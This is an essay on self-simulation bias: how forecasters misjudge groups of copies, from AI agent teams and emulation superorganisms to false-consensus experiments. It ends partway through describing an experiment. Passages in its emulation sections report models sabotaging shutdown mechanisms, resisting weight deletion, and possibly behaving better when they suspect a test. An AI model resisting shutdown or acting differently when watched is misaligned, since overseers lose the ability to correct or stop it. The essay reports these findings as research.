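# Self-simulation bias: predicting how copies of oneself would coordinate

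## Forecasting a group by imagining yourself in it

In self-simulation, a forecaster predicts what a person, a group or an AI system will do by imagining being in its place. One question that invites self-simulation is how long thirty copies of you would need to write software that takes you a month.

A forecaster asked how long thirty copies of herself would take to do a month's work might quickly answer one day. She reasons that a month contains thirty days of work, that each copy can do one, and that none of her copies will be lazy or hard to get on with. A more careful forecaster will add time for meetings and for joining the parts, and may arrive at three days or a week, but she is still imagining herself at work and multiplying.

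Predicting how copies of oneself would coordinate, a thought experiment for people, has become a practical matter for AI. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as typically several instances of one model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reports setting sixteen copies of its model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks. Anyone predicting what a larger team of this kind will do has few past cases to go by, and easily falls back on imagining what they would do themselves.

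Self-simulation bias is a systematic error in forecasting a group's behavior by imagining yourself in it, usually an overestimate of how well a group of copies would work together. The term refers to several known errors in combination, which psychologists have not established as a single effect.

### Four steps that can fail separately

The answer "a day" rests on four forecasts. The first, self-prediction, covers how long the program would take me and how I would behave as one of thirty, including whether I would write the tests, take the dull module, or give up my design for another copy's. The second, projection, uses my own choices as evidence of what the other copies would choose. The third, composition, is about whether everyone's choices fit together. The fourth, scaling, is about how the result grows with the number of workers.

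A forecaster can get some of these right and still be badly wrong about the group. Suppose a programmer knows that she and her twenty-nine teammates would all begin with the login screen. Her self-prediction and her projection are both correct, but she may still fail to foresee that the team will end up with thirty login screens and no database.

Scaling can make the forecast too low even when no one duplicates work. If three of the thirty days go into deciding what the program should do, and the team cannot divide that work, thirty copies need at least 3 + 27/30 = 3.9 days, nearly four times the one day that simple division gives. If the job would really have taken one person 45 days, with the same tenth indivisible, they need at least 5.85 days. Researchers have studied optimism about how long a task takes as the planning fallacy, and optimism about larger teams as the team scaling fallacy.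 Larger teams also bring losses that this arithmetic leaves out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents building a computer game. The share of proposed changes that ended up in the common program fell as the teams grew, steeply for two older models.

### What changes when the others are exact copies

A copy is an agent that starts with the same dispositions as another, though its memory and situation may differ afterwards. In an ordinary group, projection is the obvious source of error, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, a tendency psychologists call false consensus. This is much less of a problem among exact copies. If you would start with the login screen, so would the other twenty-nine, at least in the first minute. By the afternoon, one copy has spent three hours on a bug that the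 others never met, which makes projection slightly less reliable. But projection is still nearly correct, so the main error in a forecast about copies must come from the other three steps.

Accurate self-prediction may matter more when the group is made up of one's own copies. Someone who forecasts the behaviour of thirty different colleagues will overrate some and underrate others, so part of the error cancels. If she forecasts thirty copies of herself, the errors don't cancel because she makes the same one for every copy.

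There is good evidence that people tend to make that error in their own favor. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports four studies in which people consistently overestimated how likely they were to act generously or selflessly, but predicted others' behavior considerably more accurately. Two further studies traced part of the gap to base rates, or how often people in general do something. Participants readily used base rates to predict others but were unwilling to consult them when predicting themselves. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists cooperating with another person when money is at stake as one of the acts people overpredict. None of this concerns programming, but it suggests that a forecaster might do better to imagine thirty strangers than thirty copies of herself, because she would be more willing to look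 up how people usually behave.

AI agents may be copies of one another, but they are not copies of the person forecasting their behavior. Reasoning from one Claude to fifteen more is therefore fairly safe, while reasoning from oneself to Claude is ordinary projection and carries the usual risks. Carlini writes that he had to remind himself constantly that he was building the tests "for Claude and not for myself". Each of his agents began in a fresh environment with no memory of the project, and none could tell the time, so an agent left alone would spend hours running tests. An engineer who imagined himself in the agent's place would have missed both limitations.

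### Matching and splitting

Whether copies' choices fit together depends on the task. In a matching problem, all agents must choose the same option. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which two agents who cannot communicate each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. A splitting problem requires agents to choose different options. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), a robotics paper, two robots must pick different charging bays because each bay can serve only one of them. Software work often involves both kinds of problem. The thirty copies have to use the same date format and file layout, but they also have to take different modules.

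How often would two copies match if each chose alone? Suppose there are K options, and each copy picks option 1 with probability p₁, option 2 with probability p₂, and so on. The copies have the same probabilities because they have the same dispositions, but each makes its own draw. Both pick option 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both pick option 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and since these outcomes exclude one another, the chance of a match is their sum:

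P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the self-agreement rate. The chance that the two copies differ is one minus this rate.

If each copy independently has a 60% chance of starting with the database and a 40% chance of starting with the interface, both start with the database 36% of the time and both start with the interface 16% of the time. They therefore make the same choice 52% of the time and different choices 48% of the time. Two fair coins would match 50% of the time, so two agents with identical minds are only slightly more likely than the coins to agree, and slightly less likely to divide the work.

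| Chance that each copy picks the database | Two copies match | Two copies differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 48% |
| 80% | 68% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A stronger lean toward the same option raises the matching rate, and similarity between the agents doesn't make up for a weak lean. If the 60/40 copy is paired with a stranger who leans 90/10 the same way, the two match 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), which is more often than the copy would match another copy of itself. A shared disposition means only that two agents have the same probabilities. They coordinate only if their choices depend on each other or on an outside signal that guides both.

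The copies at the bottom of the table are deterministic. They get the best possible result in every matching problem and the worst possible result in every splitting problem, as Ballestero and colleagues prove for two users who run the same deterministic program on the same input. Real models sometimes come close to this behavior. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, thirty agents started at the same moment, and eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". Any two of the thirty agents, drawn at random, had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name.

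At the other extreme, the copies spread their choices evenly over the K options, and the matching rate falls to its minimum of 1/K. No change to the model can lower it further while the copies draw independently from the same distribution. Yuan and colleagues calculate this for two copies that must collect eight targets between them. The copies collide on the first move at least one time in eight. Even if they adjust their probabilities perfectly as the targets disappear, they finish the task without a collision at most 27% of the time.

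Both problems are harder with thirty agents. With the 60/40 lean, all thirty agree by chance about once in 4.5 million attempts. If there are thirty modules and each copy picks one at random, the chance that every module gets exactly one owner is about one in 780 billion. Requiring a perfect split is too strict for most projects, though, because a random draw still covers about nineteen of the thirty modules on average, and copies that can see which modules are taken will fill the gaps in the next round or two.

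### Why thinking about the other copy does not settle it

Letting each agent reason about its partner is an obvious remedy, but it can fail when the partner is a copy. If two identical robots each expect the other to go left, both go right and meet at the same bay. In what Yuan and colleagues call the symmetry trap, copies make the same choice when they need to divide things between them, and any randomness or second-guessing that separates them also separates them when they need to meet. An agent that predicts its copy reproduces its own reasoning, including its indecision. In their experiments, agents instructed to predict their partner named its next target correctly more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same one, which the team could have managed without predictions, and only about 30% of the time when they had to divide the targets.

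Copies can divide work without communicating if they differ in some way and follow a rule that assigns tasks based on that difference. If the thirty programmers are numbered, for example, each can take the module with her number. They need both the difference and the rule. When Yuan and colleagues only labelled one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower", and removed the randomness from their output, the pair failed every episode in which it had to divide the targets, because the labels didn't determine which targets each agent should take. When the agents instead worked out a division from the scene and took the part assigned to their role, they succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 71.1% for agents that used the same information to predict what their partner would do.

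The difference can also come from the surroundings. Carlini's sixteen agents divided the work easily while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When the task became compiling the Linux kernel, a single large job, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. He rebuilt the test so that different agents met different bugs, and they made progress again. A forecaster who pictured sixteen reasonable colleagues would probably have expected them to sort this out among themselves.

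### Which way the error runs

The evidence is stronger for some of these errors than for others. Research on self-prediction goes back decades, but most of it concerns everyday behavior. The matching formula is exact when the copies choose independently, but they no longer do once they can talk or watch one another. Findings on how AI teams scale come from a few software projects that used particular models, and some of those findings have already changed with newer models.

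The bias can also make forecasts about a group too pessimistic. Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people and 16 language models open-ended tasks such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31% of the time. When only different answers earned a reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time and the people 4%. Someone who uses human behaviour to predict AI copies would therefore underestimate the copies' success when matching is rewarded and overestimate it when differing is rewarded. The comparison is imperfect because the people were strangers, and no experimenter can pair a person with a copy.

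Other results also give reason not to assume that copies coordinate badly. Aharon and colleagues found that models often equal or outperform people at coordinating without communication, though the models fail where the obvious answer depends on culture. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that general-purpose coding agents, practising only against themselves, achieved the best results so far on two tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. This problem had seemed to need new algorithms.

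Telling a model that its partner is a copy has no dependable effect either. It improved results by about two percentage points in Ballestero and colleagues' experiments. It worsened them in a signalling game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), because the models acted as though they and their copies shared a "natural" convention when they did not.

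## Predicted societies of copies: brain emulations and AI firms

Writers were predicting societies of copies long before anyone could run sixteen copies of a language model. Most imagined copies of people. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. If someone built one, they could copy it as easily as any other file.

### Copies that accept deletion

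Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected competition to favor superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Shulman's reasons are mostly economic. People work far better at some hours than at others. An employer could save an emulation at its peak, start a copy from that file whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also put thousands or millions of copies through different training courses, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion, while a member of a superorganism would accept it.

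Deletion also makes copies easier to trust. Copies of one saved file start with the same loyalties, so an employer can learn about all of them by exhaustively examining a few, both in staged situations and by inspecting the software. But copies change as their experiences diverge. Shulman proposes that each copy consent to being deleted after a limited time, before its values can drift, and replaced by a fresh copy. A government could staff an army or a police force with billions of such copies, all wanting the same thing.

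Much of this follows from the premise that an emulation is a file. Files are easy to copy, the copies start out identical, and testing a few could show how a billion would behave. To argue that emulations would consent to deletion, Shulman has to rely instead on how people think and feel. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters and personal identity does not. To them, being replaced by last night's copy might seem no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might see deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies carried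 on her life.

Shulman points out that the survey asked about a successor, whereas a member of a superorganism gives way to siblings made from a common ancestor. To close that gap, he imagines a person, A, who makes two copies of herself, B and C, and cares equally about both. A will probably get more of what she wants if B and C also care equally about each other. So even someone who cares only about her own successors has a reason to train them to care about their siblings.

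His argument also doesn't require most people to consent. If copying drives wages down to the cost of renting hardware, a modest productivity advantage lets a willing lineage of copies outbid everyone else for computers. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point about selection at Econlib (2016), criticizing economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson predicts that most emulations will be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Caplan asked why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group would not choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He argued that if they did, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

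Hanson had gathered some of his material by asking his blog's readers. In *Help Me Imagine*, he invited them to suppose that their close-knit community had been so successful that someone made a hundred exact copies of it five years ago, and asked whether they would want to know how many of the other copies of themselves were still married. He knew they would answer from their present habits, so he asked how people would feel if they had grown up with such copying. This is difficult to self-simulate, because the reader has to imagine both a new situation and a different childhood.

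### A firm staffed by one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies similar ideas to AI. He says he does not have emulations in mind, and he is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. His example is Google, run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. The AIs exchange internal representations instead of sentences, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". When a team or a whole firm works well, its owner can duplicate it along with its culture, which is impossible with a human company.

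It is safe to assume that software is cheap to copy and that the copies start with the same knowledge. Patel also concludes that the firm would have no principal-agent problem, meaning that no employee would pursue goals other than the company's. This holds only if training gave the first AI manager the company's goals, because its copies share whatever goals it has. However, Patel expects the problem to get worse between the AI staff, who would know everything, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing.

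Merging is a forecast about technology, and *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* contains a similar one, in which an AI that has mastered contract law passes the relevant weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) to others like a file. One reader wondered whether this would still work once models can learn continually, since each copy would then have its own weights. Patel also questions the exchange of internal representations, suggesting that firms may prefer short, discrete messages because compressing a thought forces the sender to work out what matters.

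Some forecasts add up the copies' labor and leave out their behavior. *How large of an army could you make* estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI could run on the machines used to train it. Its figure for 2050 is around a million copies, each working at 100 times human speed, or a hundred million years of work every year. A worked example in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise assumes that twice as many copies produce twice the output. Both are reasonable ways to count labor, but they leave out work that cannot be divided. In an example from the army estimate itself, a billion people with one second each could not solve a mathematics-olympiad problem that one person with a billion seconds would find easy.

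### Why copies might do better than people

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, makes the best argument for optimism, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine being a copy. He observes that human companies stop growing at some size because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. He attributes many of those costs to differences in values. For example, buyers distrust even honest sellers because some sellers hide faults, and firms pay for auditors because employees serve themselves. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Dai argues that if every worker in a company were an AGI that served the chief executive, nearly all of these costs would disappear. He sees no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

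When two agents want exactly the same outcome, neither gains by deceiving the other, so each can believe what the other says. A human division head may exaggerate her costs to protect her budget, but a copy that cares only about the firm's total profit has no reason to. Shared goals would also reduce process loss, which is the output a group loses to coordination, weak motivation or conflict. They would remove the conflict and probably much of the weak motivation.

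However, copies with identical dispositions may not share goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, raises the possibility that a copy's goals are indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. Thirty copies that all want the program finished are allies, but they are rivals if each wants its own design adopted, even though they would all describe their goal in the same words.

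Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked in large companies, also objected to Dai's post. His difficulty had been understanding the company's plan, so far as it had one, rather than being at odds with his employers. The plan was large and complex, and explaining it would take a lot of effort even if the staff were perfectly loyal. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives a simpler example, a car dealership whose salespeople don't know which cars the marketing department has advertised. Nobody is hiding the information, but the two groups sit apart and seldom talk.

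Dai replied that divisions could run like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination promised an unusual gain. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly, and Dai could not find out what other factors Hanson meant. Splitting problems are at least one such factor, since two identical robots with the same goal can still drive to the same bay.

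Hanson's own case against copy clans is about skills and favoritism. In *Cooperate or specialize*, he argues that failures to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, where each side gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if they do, are a tiny fraction of what goes wrong in a modern economy. Family clans cooperate well, yet industrial societies weakened them so that people could move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. He expects firms of emulations to be wary of copy clans for the same reasons. These concerns apply less to AI. As Dai points out, a firm that gives every job to the best available emulation ends up employing many people with different values, whereas copies of an AGI could probably learn different specialties and keep the same values.

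Neither side measured how much of a company's loss comes from conflict and how much from communication, and Shah's evidence was his own work experience. Dai acknowledged the general danger of relying on theory, which once led many intellectuals to think that central planning would outperform markets.

### One agent or many

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo analyzes groups of AIs much as one might analyze groups of people. He argues that humans overtook chimpanzees because millions of people pooled what they learned over generations, and that no single human was clever enough to do it alone. A developer who trains one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it and let the copies share knowledge. Ngo suggests that humans might find such a collective easier to understand than a single AGI capable of the same intellectual work, because its members have to put their thoughts into a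 common language. The collective could also reorganize itself more easily, but it might be harder to retrain, since it's difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a joint success.

The incentive to copy follows from the economics of software, but Ngo bases his picture of how the members would behave on human groups, with their norms and diverging aims. He expects a collective to be less single-minded than one AGI because its members may have different goals. Dai's premise is nearly the opposite, that all the workers serve one person from the start. They may be imagining different training, since cooperation in Ngo's collective emerges because it suits each member's incentives. *The Pando Problem* warns that quite a few ideas in AI safety borrow assumptions about individuality from human experience in this way.

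In the comments on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a natural boundary between one AI and many. HCH, an imagined tree of copies that answer one another's questions, could count as either. He listed nine possible relations between two running AIs, ranging from bit-for-bit identity to entirely different designs, with several kinds of shared network and shared memory in between. The list is useful because forecasts about "copies" often switch between these relations. For example, Carlini's agents shared a model but no memories, whereas Shulman's emulations would remember the same childhood.

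Dai and Ngo spent most of their exchange in that thread on the burden of proof. Dai argued that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe, so a collective is not "safer" merely because it is less goal-directed. Ngo answered that such abstract predictions deserve little confidence until someone spells out their assumptions. He also doubted that easy coordination would matter much, because AGIs would differ so widely in intelligence. He suggested that someone a thousand years ago might have called the corruption of honor a threat to humanity's existence, and said that modern forecasters need to show that their own concepts are clearer than that.

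### The clone who changes her mind

Clones in fiction often turn on the person they came from. Betrayal makes for good drama, but people who plan to use clones may also misjudge them because they tend to picture an idealized self when they imagine remote possibilities, and no one can clone herself yet. They assume the clone will sacrifice itself for the greater good because they like to think they would. In the fantasy novel *Mother of Learning*, the hero creates temporary duplicates that he can dismiss at will. The duplicates have his mind, but once they exist they feel differently about the arrangement, because they are about to disappear and he isn't, and they start playing pranks on him.

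The argument rests on the general claim that people predict themselves poorly in situations they have never faced, since a novel is not evidence about copies. Epley and Dunning's studies of generosity support this claim. People can also be too pessimistic in their predictions, as when someone who expected to hate managing people finds that she enjoys it.

The objection is serious for some of Shulman's grounds for consent. A philosopher who believes she would survive teleportation has never stood in front of the machine, and the soldier is only a thought experiment. The objection does less damage to his argument from selection and testing, because the employer would not need to trust anyone's self-prediction. It could start a copy, tell it that its hour was up, and watch what it did. If the copy refused, the employer could try another person. The testers might have seen deletion a thousand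 times, even though each copy would be facing it for the first time. Forecasters would then need to ask whether anyone competent reliably accepts deletion, rather than whether they would accept it themselves.

Reliability would be hard to establish. A copy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing would get through a hundred trials without refusing about 90% of the time, yet an employer that ordered a million deletions would face about a thousand refusals. A copy might also behave better if it suspected it was being tested.

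Language models allow a rough version of the experiment. *How to Count AIs* discusses tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. The paper takes this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, as a superorganism requires. But the added message also made shutdown sound more final and personal, which alone might have increased resistance.

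Training also affects these attitudes. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained five models to hold different ideas of what they are. Versions that learned to identify with their weights, tools and memory together rejected deletion of the weights in 19% to 70% of responses, depending on the model. In four of the five models, a version that identified with its weights alone rejected it more often. This fits Shulman's expectation that whoever makes the copies can shape their willingness to stop. But deleting the weights ends every copy that depends on them, while a superorganism only requires one copy to stop.

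### Mistakes that every copy makes

Loyal, willing copies can still all be wrong about the same thing. Hanson noted that an exact copy doing exactly what you do might teach you nothing, except perhaps that your actions aren't random. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines a humanity divided into clans of genetic clones, who resemble identical twins more than copied files. Each clan could learn about itself quickly and cheaply, but its discoveries, such as a cure for cancer, might not work for other clans.

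Suppose that each reviewer of a program misses 10% of its bugs. If two reviewers' misses are independent, both overlook 1% of the bugs. Now suppose the reviewers are copies who all miss the same 5% of bugs, and each misses another 5% independently. Two copies would both overlook about 5.3%, and a thousand copies would still overlook 5%. Faster communication would not help them find the shared 5%, because no copy would have noticed those bugs.

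This is a problem for Patel's firm, where copies of one manager review one another's decisions, and for Shulman's testing, because any flaw the examiners miss is then present in every copy. Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties between rival states would do better. He suggests joint inspection teams, with copies from each side's lineage and a separate alarm for every member. He designed these teams to address distrust, but members from different lineages would also be less likely to overlook the same things. Gwern also sees an advantage in uniformity, because a clan that has watched thousands of its members fail in the same way knows what to guard against.

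### Which disputes data could settle

Shared blind spots are the easiest to measure. Researchers can have several copies of one model and a group of different models review the same work, then count the errors that every reviewer in each group misses. They can also now test Dai and Shah's disagreement, because a team of AI copies with a common task is close to the company they were arguing about. If the copies share a goal, any losses must come from something other than conflicting interests. To test a model's concern for its copies, researchers can tell it about its shutdown in the same words each time and change only whether other copies will continue to run.

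A copy's behavior in such a test reveals whether it believes deletion is death, but not whether that belief is true. Shulman's prediction depends only on the behavior. There will be no evidence about how human emulations would react until someone builds one. Language models are a poor substitute because developers can train them to accept what a person might not.

Until then, people who imagine the same society of copies can reach different answers and have no way to decide between them. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what would happen if billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann were doing the world's work and decided that they should be in charge. He wasn't sure of the answer. The person who started the discussion thought the copies would not decide anything collectively,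 because cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial. That person expected most of the copies to end up working for whichever humans had made them or worked with them most closely.

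## A sandwich board on campus: false consensus and its critics

Two people may disagree about how the same society of copies would behave because each imagines copies of themselves. Psychologists have studied this kind of projection since at least 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that the more students admitted to cheating, the more cheating they expected of other students. Ross, Greene and House (1977) ran the best-known experiments at Stanford. Their paper, *The "False Consensus Effect"*, named the pattern and tried to show that it was not just an artifact of questionnaires.

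### Four studies at Stanford

In the first study, 320 undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket had filmed a shopper praising the store and wanted permission to use the film in a television commercial. The other stories involved a speeding fine, a vote on whether to write term papers alone or in groups, and a referendum on the space program. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

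In all four stories, students who chose an option gave higher estimates of its popularity than students who rejected it. Those who would let the supermarket use the film guessed that 75.6% of their peers would allow it, while those who would refuse guessed 57.3%. Across the four stories, the estimates averaged 65.7% among students who chose the option and 48.5% among those who rejected it.

The second study extended the question to habits, fears and opinions. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories for each of 34 items and estimated how many college students belonged in each. On 32 items, students who placed themselves in a category gave higher estimates for it than the other students did, as expected, though the difference was often small. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57.3% of college students supported it, while the other students estimated 33.4%. The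 researchers found no significant differences for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

People may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical situation, so the last two studies compared an imagined request with a real one. An experimenter asked 80 students to put on a sandwich board, walk around campus for half an hour and record how many people spoke to them. The board read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still receive their course credit. Each ticked a box in private to agree or refuse, then estimated how many others would agree. Another 104 students read a description of the same request and said what they would have done.

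| Request | Students who agreed | Estimated agreement, by those who agreed | Estimated agreement, by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, "Eat at Joe's" | 28 of 40 (70%) | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Real, "Repent" | 20 of 40 (50%) | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Imagined, "Eat at Joe's" | 27 of 51 (53%) | 64.6% | 31.2% |
| Imagined, "Repent" | 27 of 53 (51%) | 58.3% | 29.7% |

The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 29 percentage points when the request was real and 31 when it was imagined, so the effect does not depend on the choice being hypothetical. Students who refused also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had agreed than about that of someone who had refused, while students who agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

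### A gap between estimates

The false consensus effect occurs when people who choose an option give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who choose the alternative. Ross and colleagues stress that the claim is relative. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably thinks the choice is less strange than other people do.

The definition doesn't require anyone to overestimate how many people agree with them. The students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" board guessed that 60.8% would do so, and 70% did, so their estimate was too low. Most of the error came from the students who refused, who thought 56.7% would refuse when only 30% did.

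If the students' own answers are a fair guide to their peers, the minority overestimated its share in all four stories. The largest overestimate was in the term-paper story, where the 20% who preferred group papers believed that 54.1% would vote their way. The majority's estimate of its own share was too high in one story, too low in two and about right in the other.

When two groups give different estimates of the same percentage, at least one group is wrong, but a researcher needs the true figure to find out which. Data Colada, a blog about behavioral research, gives an example in which both groups overestimated how common their own behavior was. In a survey about grocery shopping, 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% of others had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%.

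Under the relative definition, the effect is well established. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues that covered 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect overall. It also reports more recent work in which lobbyists and journalists saw public opinion as closer to their own views than it was, even though their jobs give them reason to know it.

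Ross and colleagues suggest several causes. People spend time with others who resemble them, and their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. People also fill in missing details. A reader of the supermarket story has to imagine the interviewer and the store, and if she imagines a friendly interviewer, she will think it more likely that she would sign and that others would too. Filling in details is a particular problem for self-simulation, because someone who imagines thirty copies of herself at work must invent most of the office.

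### Your own choice as a sample of one

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued from 1989 onward that much of the effect might not be a mistake. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument with an example in which two people must estimate the share of blue chips in a bag of red and blue ones. One draws a blue chip and the other draws a red one. Their estimates should differ because they have seen different evidence. A student who decides to wear the board has likewise observed one Stanford student agreeing.

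A small calculation shows how much one observation can matter. Let θ be the share of students who would agree, and suppose that a student starts out with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Her expected value for θ is then 1/2. If the true share is θ, the chance that she herself agrees is also θ. By Bayes's rule, her own "yes" therefore makes each possible value more or less plausible in proportion to θ. The new probability density is 2θ, where the 2 makes the total probability equal 1, and the expected share becomes:

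∫₀¹ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3

For a student who refuses, the density becomes 2(1 − θ) and the expected share who would agree falls to 1/3. The estimates of two students who reason perfectly can therefore differ by 33 points. The average gaps in the sandwich-board studies were slightly smaller than this, and the average gap in the four stories was about half as large.

Students who have lived among their peers for years know more than this calculation assumes, and the more they know, the less their own choice should affect their estimates. After seeing k people out of n agree, the expected share is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If a student has already seen m other people choose, her estimate should be 1/(m + 3) higher if she agrees than if she refuses. That difference is 33 percentage points when m is zero, 25 when m is one and about 4 when m is twenty. A gap between two groups is therefore not enough to prove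 that the Stanford students reasoned badly, though they may still have done so.

One objection is that a participant is not a random draw from her own point of view. Dawes asks in reply why she should be any more or less informative about Stanford students than the previous participant was. He adds that if one observation should not change an estimate, neither should the next, so a sample of 100,000 would teach us nothing.

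He also cites evidence that projection helps. In a study he ran with Mulford, students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire. Their guesses were quite accurate when they thought the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they thought the majority disagreed. In earlier work by Hoch, consumers gave their own answers too little weight when predicting those of other consumers.

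### When false consensus is truly false

Dawes accepts that people can give their own choice too much weight. Detecting this requires a stricter test than comparing two groups. Krueger and Clement (1994) tried three such tests in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*.

For the first, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements such as "I like poetry", then estimated how many adults would agree with each. Krueger and Clement knew the real percentages from a national sample, so they could check whether each student erred in the direction of her own answers.

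Sensible projection need not produce such a bias, as an example from Dawes shows. Of three people, one accepts statement A and the other two accept statement B. If everyone guesses that 5/9 of the group accept a statement they accept themselves, and 4/9 accept one they reject, their guesses are closer to the truth overall than if they all guessed one half. The person who accepts A guesses 2/9 too high for A, and the two who accept B each guess 1/9 too low for B, so these errors cancel.

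The Brown students' errors were correlated with their own answers, at 0.16 on average. Krueger and Clement's reported averages imply that agreeing with a statement raised a student's estimate of its popularity by roughly 14 points, when her agreement justified an increase of only about 6. This may be partly because Brown undergraduates are not a random sample of American adults. The students also had no sense of how typical they were, since those with unusual answers projected them onto others as much as those with common answers did.

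Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias, showed others the correct percentage after every estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this measurably reduced the bias. But projection was still useful. The students' estimates were only weakly related to the correct percentages, and that relationship vanished once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers.

In the second experiment, ninety-seven students responded to "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and then learned how one other person, supposedly drawn at random, had responded. Students whose answer differed from the other person's had all seen one yes and one no, so their estimates of how many people agree should have been about the same. But those who had agreed themselves put agreement at 58.9%, while those who had disagreed put it at 47.2%. Overall, students' own answers affected their estimates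 more than twice as much as the other person's answer did. The students also expected the other person to project their own answer onto others, yet they hardly corrected their own estimates for the same bias.

In their third experiment, Krueger and Clement returned to the sandwich board and asked 222 students to estimate how many people had agreed to wear it. The students then revised their estimates as they imagined meeting one, three and twenty participants who had all agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not, a smaller gap than the 33 points a person with no other knowledge could justify. After twenty unanimous cases the gap was still 15 points, when it should have been about 4.

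However, the students made a larger error in the same experiment: they learned far too little from other people's choices. After twenty agreements, those who would wear the board should have estimated about 96% and those who wouldn't about 91%, but they estimated 67% and 52%. This error alone would keep their own choice influential. A separate group that imagined drawing twenty blue chips in a row from an urn came closer, estimating 84% when the correct answer was 95%.

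The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel therefore asked whether the cause is self-centeredness or a failure to use other information. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2000), they paid participants to estimate others' choices and, in half of the rounds, told them what some of the others had chosen. In those rounds, participants gave their own choice too little weight.

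They then brought the effect back. In Engelmann and Strobel (2004), *The False Consensus Effect*, 128 students in groups of four each decided whether to start a lottery that took 2 euros from every member of the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. They could then win 15 euros by guessing exactly how many of the twelve people in the other groups had started one. Some students were told how many lotteries their own group had started. Others saw only their payoff, but could work out the number from its last digit. For example, a payoff of 24 euros was possible only with three lotteries.

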